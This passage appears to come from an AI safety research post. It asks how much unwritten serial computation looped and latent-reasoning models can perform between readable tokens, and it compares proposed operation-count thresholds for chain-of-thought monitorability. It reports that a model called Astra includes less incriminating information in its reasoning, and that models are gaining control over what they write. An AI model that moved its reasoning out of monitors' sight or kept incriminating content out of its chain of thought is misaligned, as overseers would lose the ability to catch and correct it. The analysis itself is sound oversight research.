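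The picture changes if the model cannot write anything down. Arike mentions an experiment in which multiplying the number of layers by only 1.3 doubled the length of task that a model could complete without a chain of thought. If that held for a doubling of depth, the length would grow by a factor of

$2^{\,\log 2 / \log 1.3} \approx 6.2$

Arike has limited confidence in the 1.3 figure because the models in the experiment differed in other ways too. He also expects loops to help less than new layers would.

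Both kinds of estimate could be right. A model that can write out its reasoning has little need for extra depth, because writing another token provides more, but a model that can't write has no substitute for depth. Looping could therefore add a little to what a model can do overall and considerably more to what it can do without writing. Greenblatt worries about the second effect.

### Counting operations

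We can judge these designs against a fixed scale that Roger proposed for deciding whether an AI reasons mainly in text. He counts only "heavy" serial operations, such as matrix multiplications. To count as a text-based reasoner, a model must have no path of more than 100,000 such operations without passing through a form people can understand, such as tokens. It must also use at least a million operations in total to produce its answer, which ensures that the definition covers models that reason at length. Arike considers 100,000 too generous and uses 10,000.

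One forward pass of Qwen3-235B takes about 470 serial operations, at five per layer. The table applies the same rate to other designs, so its figures are rough.

| Computation with no readable token in between | Layers | Serial operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Coconut, six latent steps and the pass that starts the answer | 84 | 420 |
| Qwen3-235B, one pass | 94 | 470 |
| Ouro, four loops | 96 | 480 |
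| Huginn, 32 loops | 132 | 660 |
| Qwen3-235B, if it looped twice | 188 | 940 |
| Twice the depth of GPT-4, if GPT-4 had 120 layers | 240 | 1,200 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 260 | 1,300 |
| Qwen3-235B, 22 unbroken passes | 2,068 | 10,340 |
| Qwen3-235B, 213 unbroken passes | 20,022 | 100,110 |

By this count, the best-known experiment with a continuous chain of thought had less unwritten depth than a single pass of a large ordinary model. If Pachocki's statement covers everything that happens between tokens, Astra is also far below both thresholds. Even with a 120-layer GPT-4 as the reference, Astra would need to be more than eight times deeper to reach 10,000.

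A continuous chain of vectors would pass the thresholds more easily than a looped model. A looped model as deep as Qwen3-235B would need 22 loops for every token to pass 10,000, and it would run them all even when the next word was obvious. A continuous chain in the same model would pass 10,000 at its 22nd step and 100,000 at its 213th. Written chains already run to thousands of tokens, so latent chains of similar length would pass both thresholds early on. Sheffield and colleagues likewise note that a thousand steps of Coconut multiply the depth of one pass by a thousand, while a looped model could stay close to the current range.

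Roger and Redwood count operations differently. Roger counts about 400 in a pass of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, so the limit of 100,000 allows about 250 passes. Redwood's measure, which Sheffield and colleagues use, also counts the many small additions inside each matrix multiplication. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores above 12,000 on that measure, so applying Arike's threshold of 10,000 to those scores would wrongly classify an ordinary model as neuralese.

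### Whether the thresholds are too high

Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks limits like these give false comfort. He asked experts in circuit complexity whether limiting the depth of a model's computation makes it safe, and he reports that so far they have agreed the limit has to be very low to achieve much. He calls a limit in the hundreds before each token "a fake bound", comparable to saying that someone monitors the chain of thought without saying how often the monitor fails. Arike assumes Irving means hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed 100 operations.

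The depth theorems support Irving. In principle, a hundred layers are enough to track five shuffled objects through millions of instructions, so no proof shows that a network this deep must write its reasoning down. Ordinary models also fail his test, so their safety never depended on a theorem about depth.

Experiments are more reassuring, because trained models use much less of their depth than the theorems allow. Judging by Anthropic's arithmetic example, Claude can fit about a dozen steps in a pass. If two loops doubled that to two dozen, the model would still have to write down most long calculations. At 10,000 operations, the same crude scaling gives more than 250 unwritten steps, enough for considerable planning. Arike's threshold is therefore more useful for labeling a new kind of model than for setting a safe limit, and Roger's threshold is even higher.

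Sheffield and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off for looped models. They expect concern to grow with depth.

### Depth between readable tokens

Readable reasoning is useful for oversight mainly because models need it. Suppose a task takes 1,000 layers of consecutive work that can't be shortened. A 100-layer model needs ten passes, so it has to put intermediate results into at least nine tokens. A 200-layer model needs only four such tokens, and a 1,000-layer model needs none. Doubling the number of layers leaves a long task partly visible but lets the model do more short tasks without writing any intermediate results. Even when the model must write something, the text may not be clear or honest.

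Astra's reasoning has become less informative to monitors, though the cause is in dispute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, although it is better behaved overall. According to The Stack, its chains are often shorter and more often nearly empty, and OpenAI is confident that architectural changes are not the cause. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) points to better pretraining, which has made models much smarter without written reasoning, and to models' growing ability to control what they write. He adds that developers have to supervise more of the text, as reasoning mixes with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI found that the decline goes along with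 stronger unwritten reasoning, but this doesn't settle the cause, because greater depth could have strengthened that reasoning.
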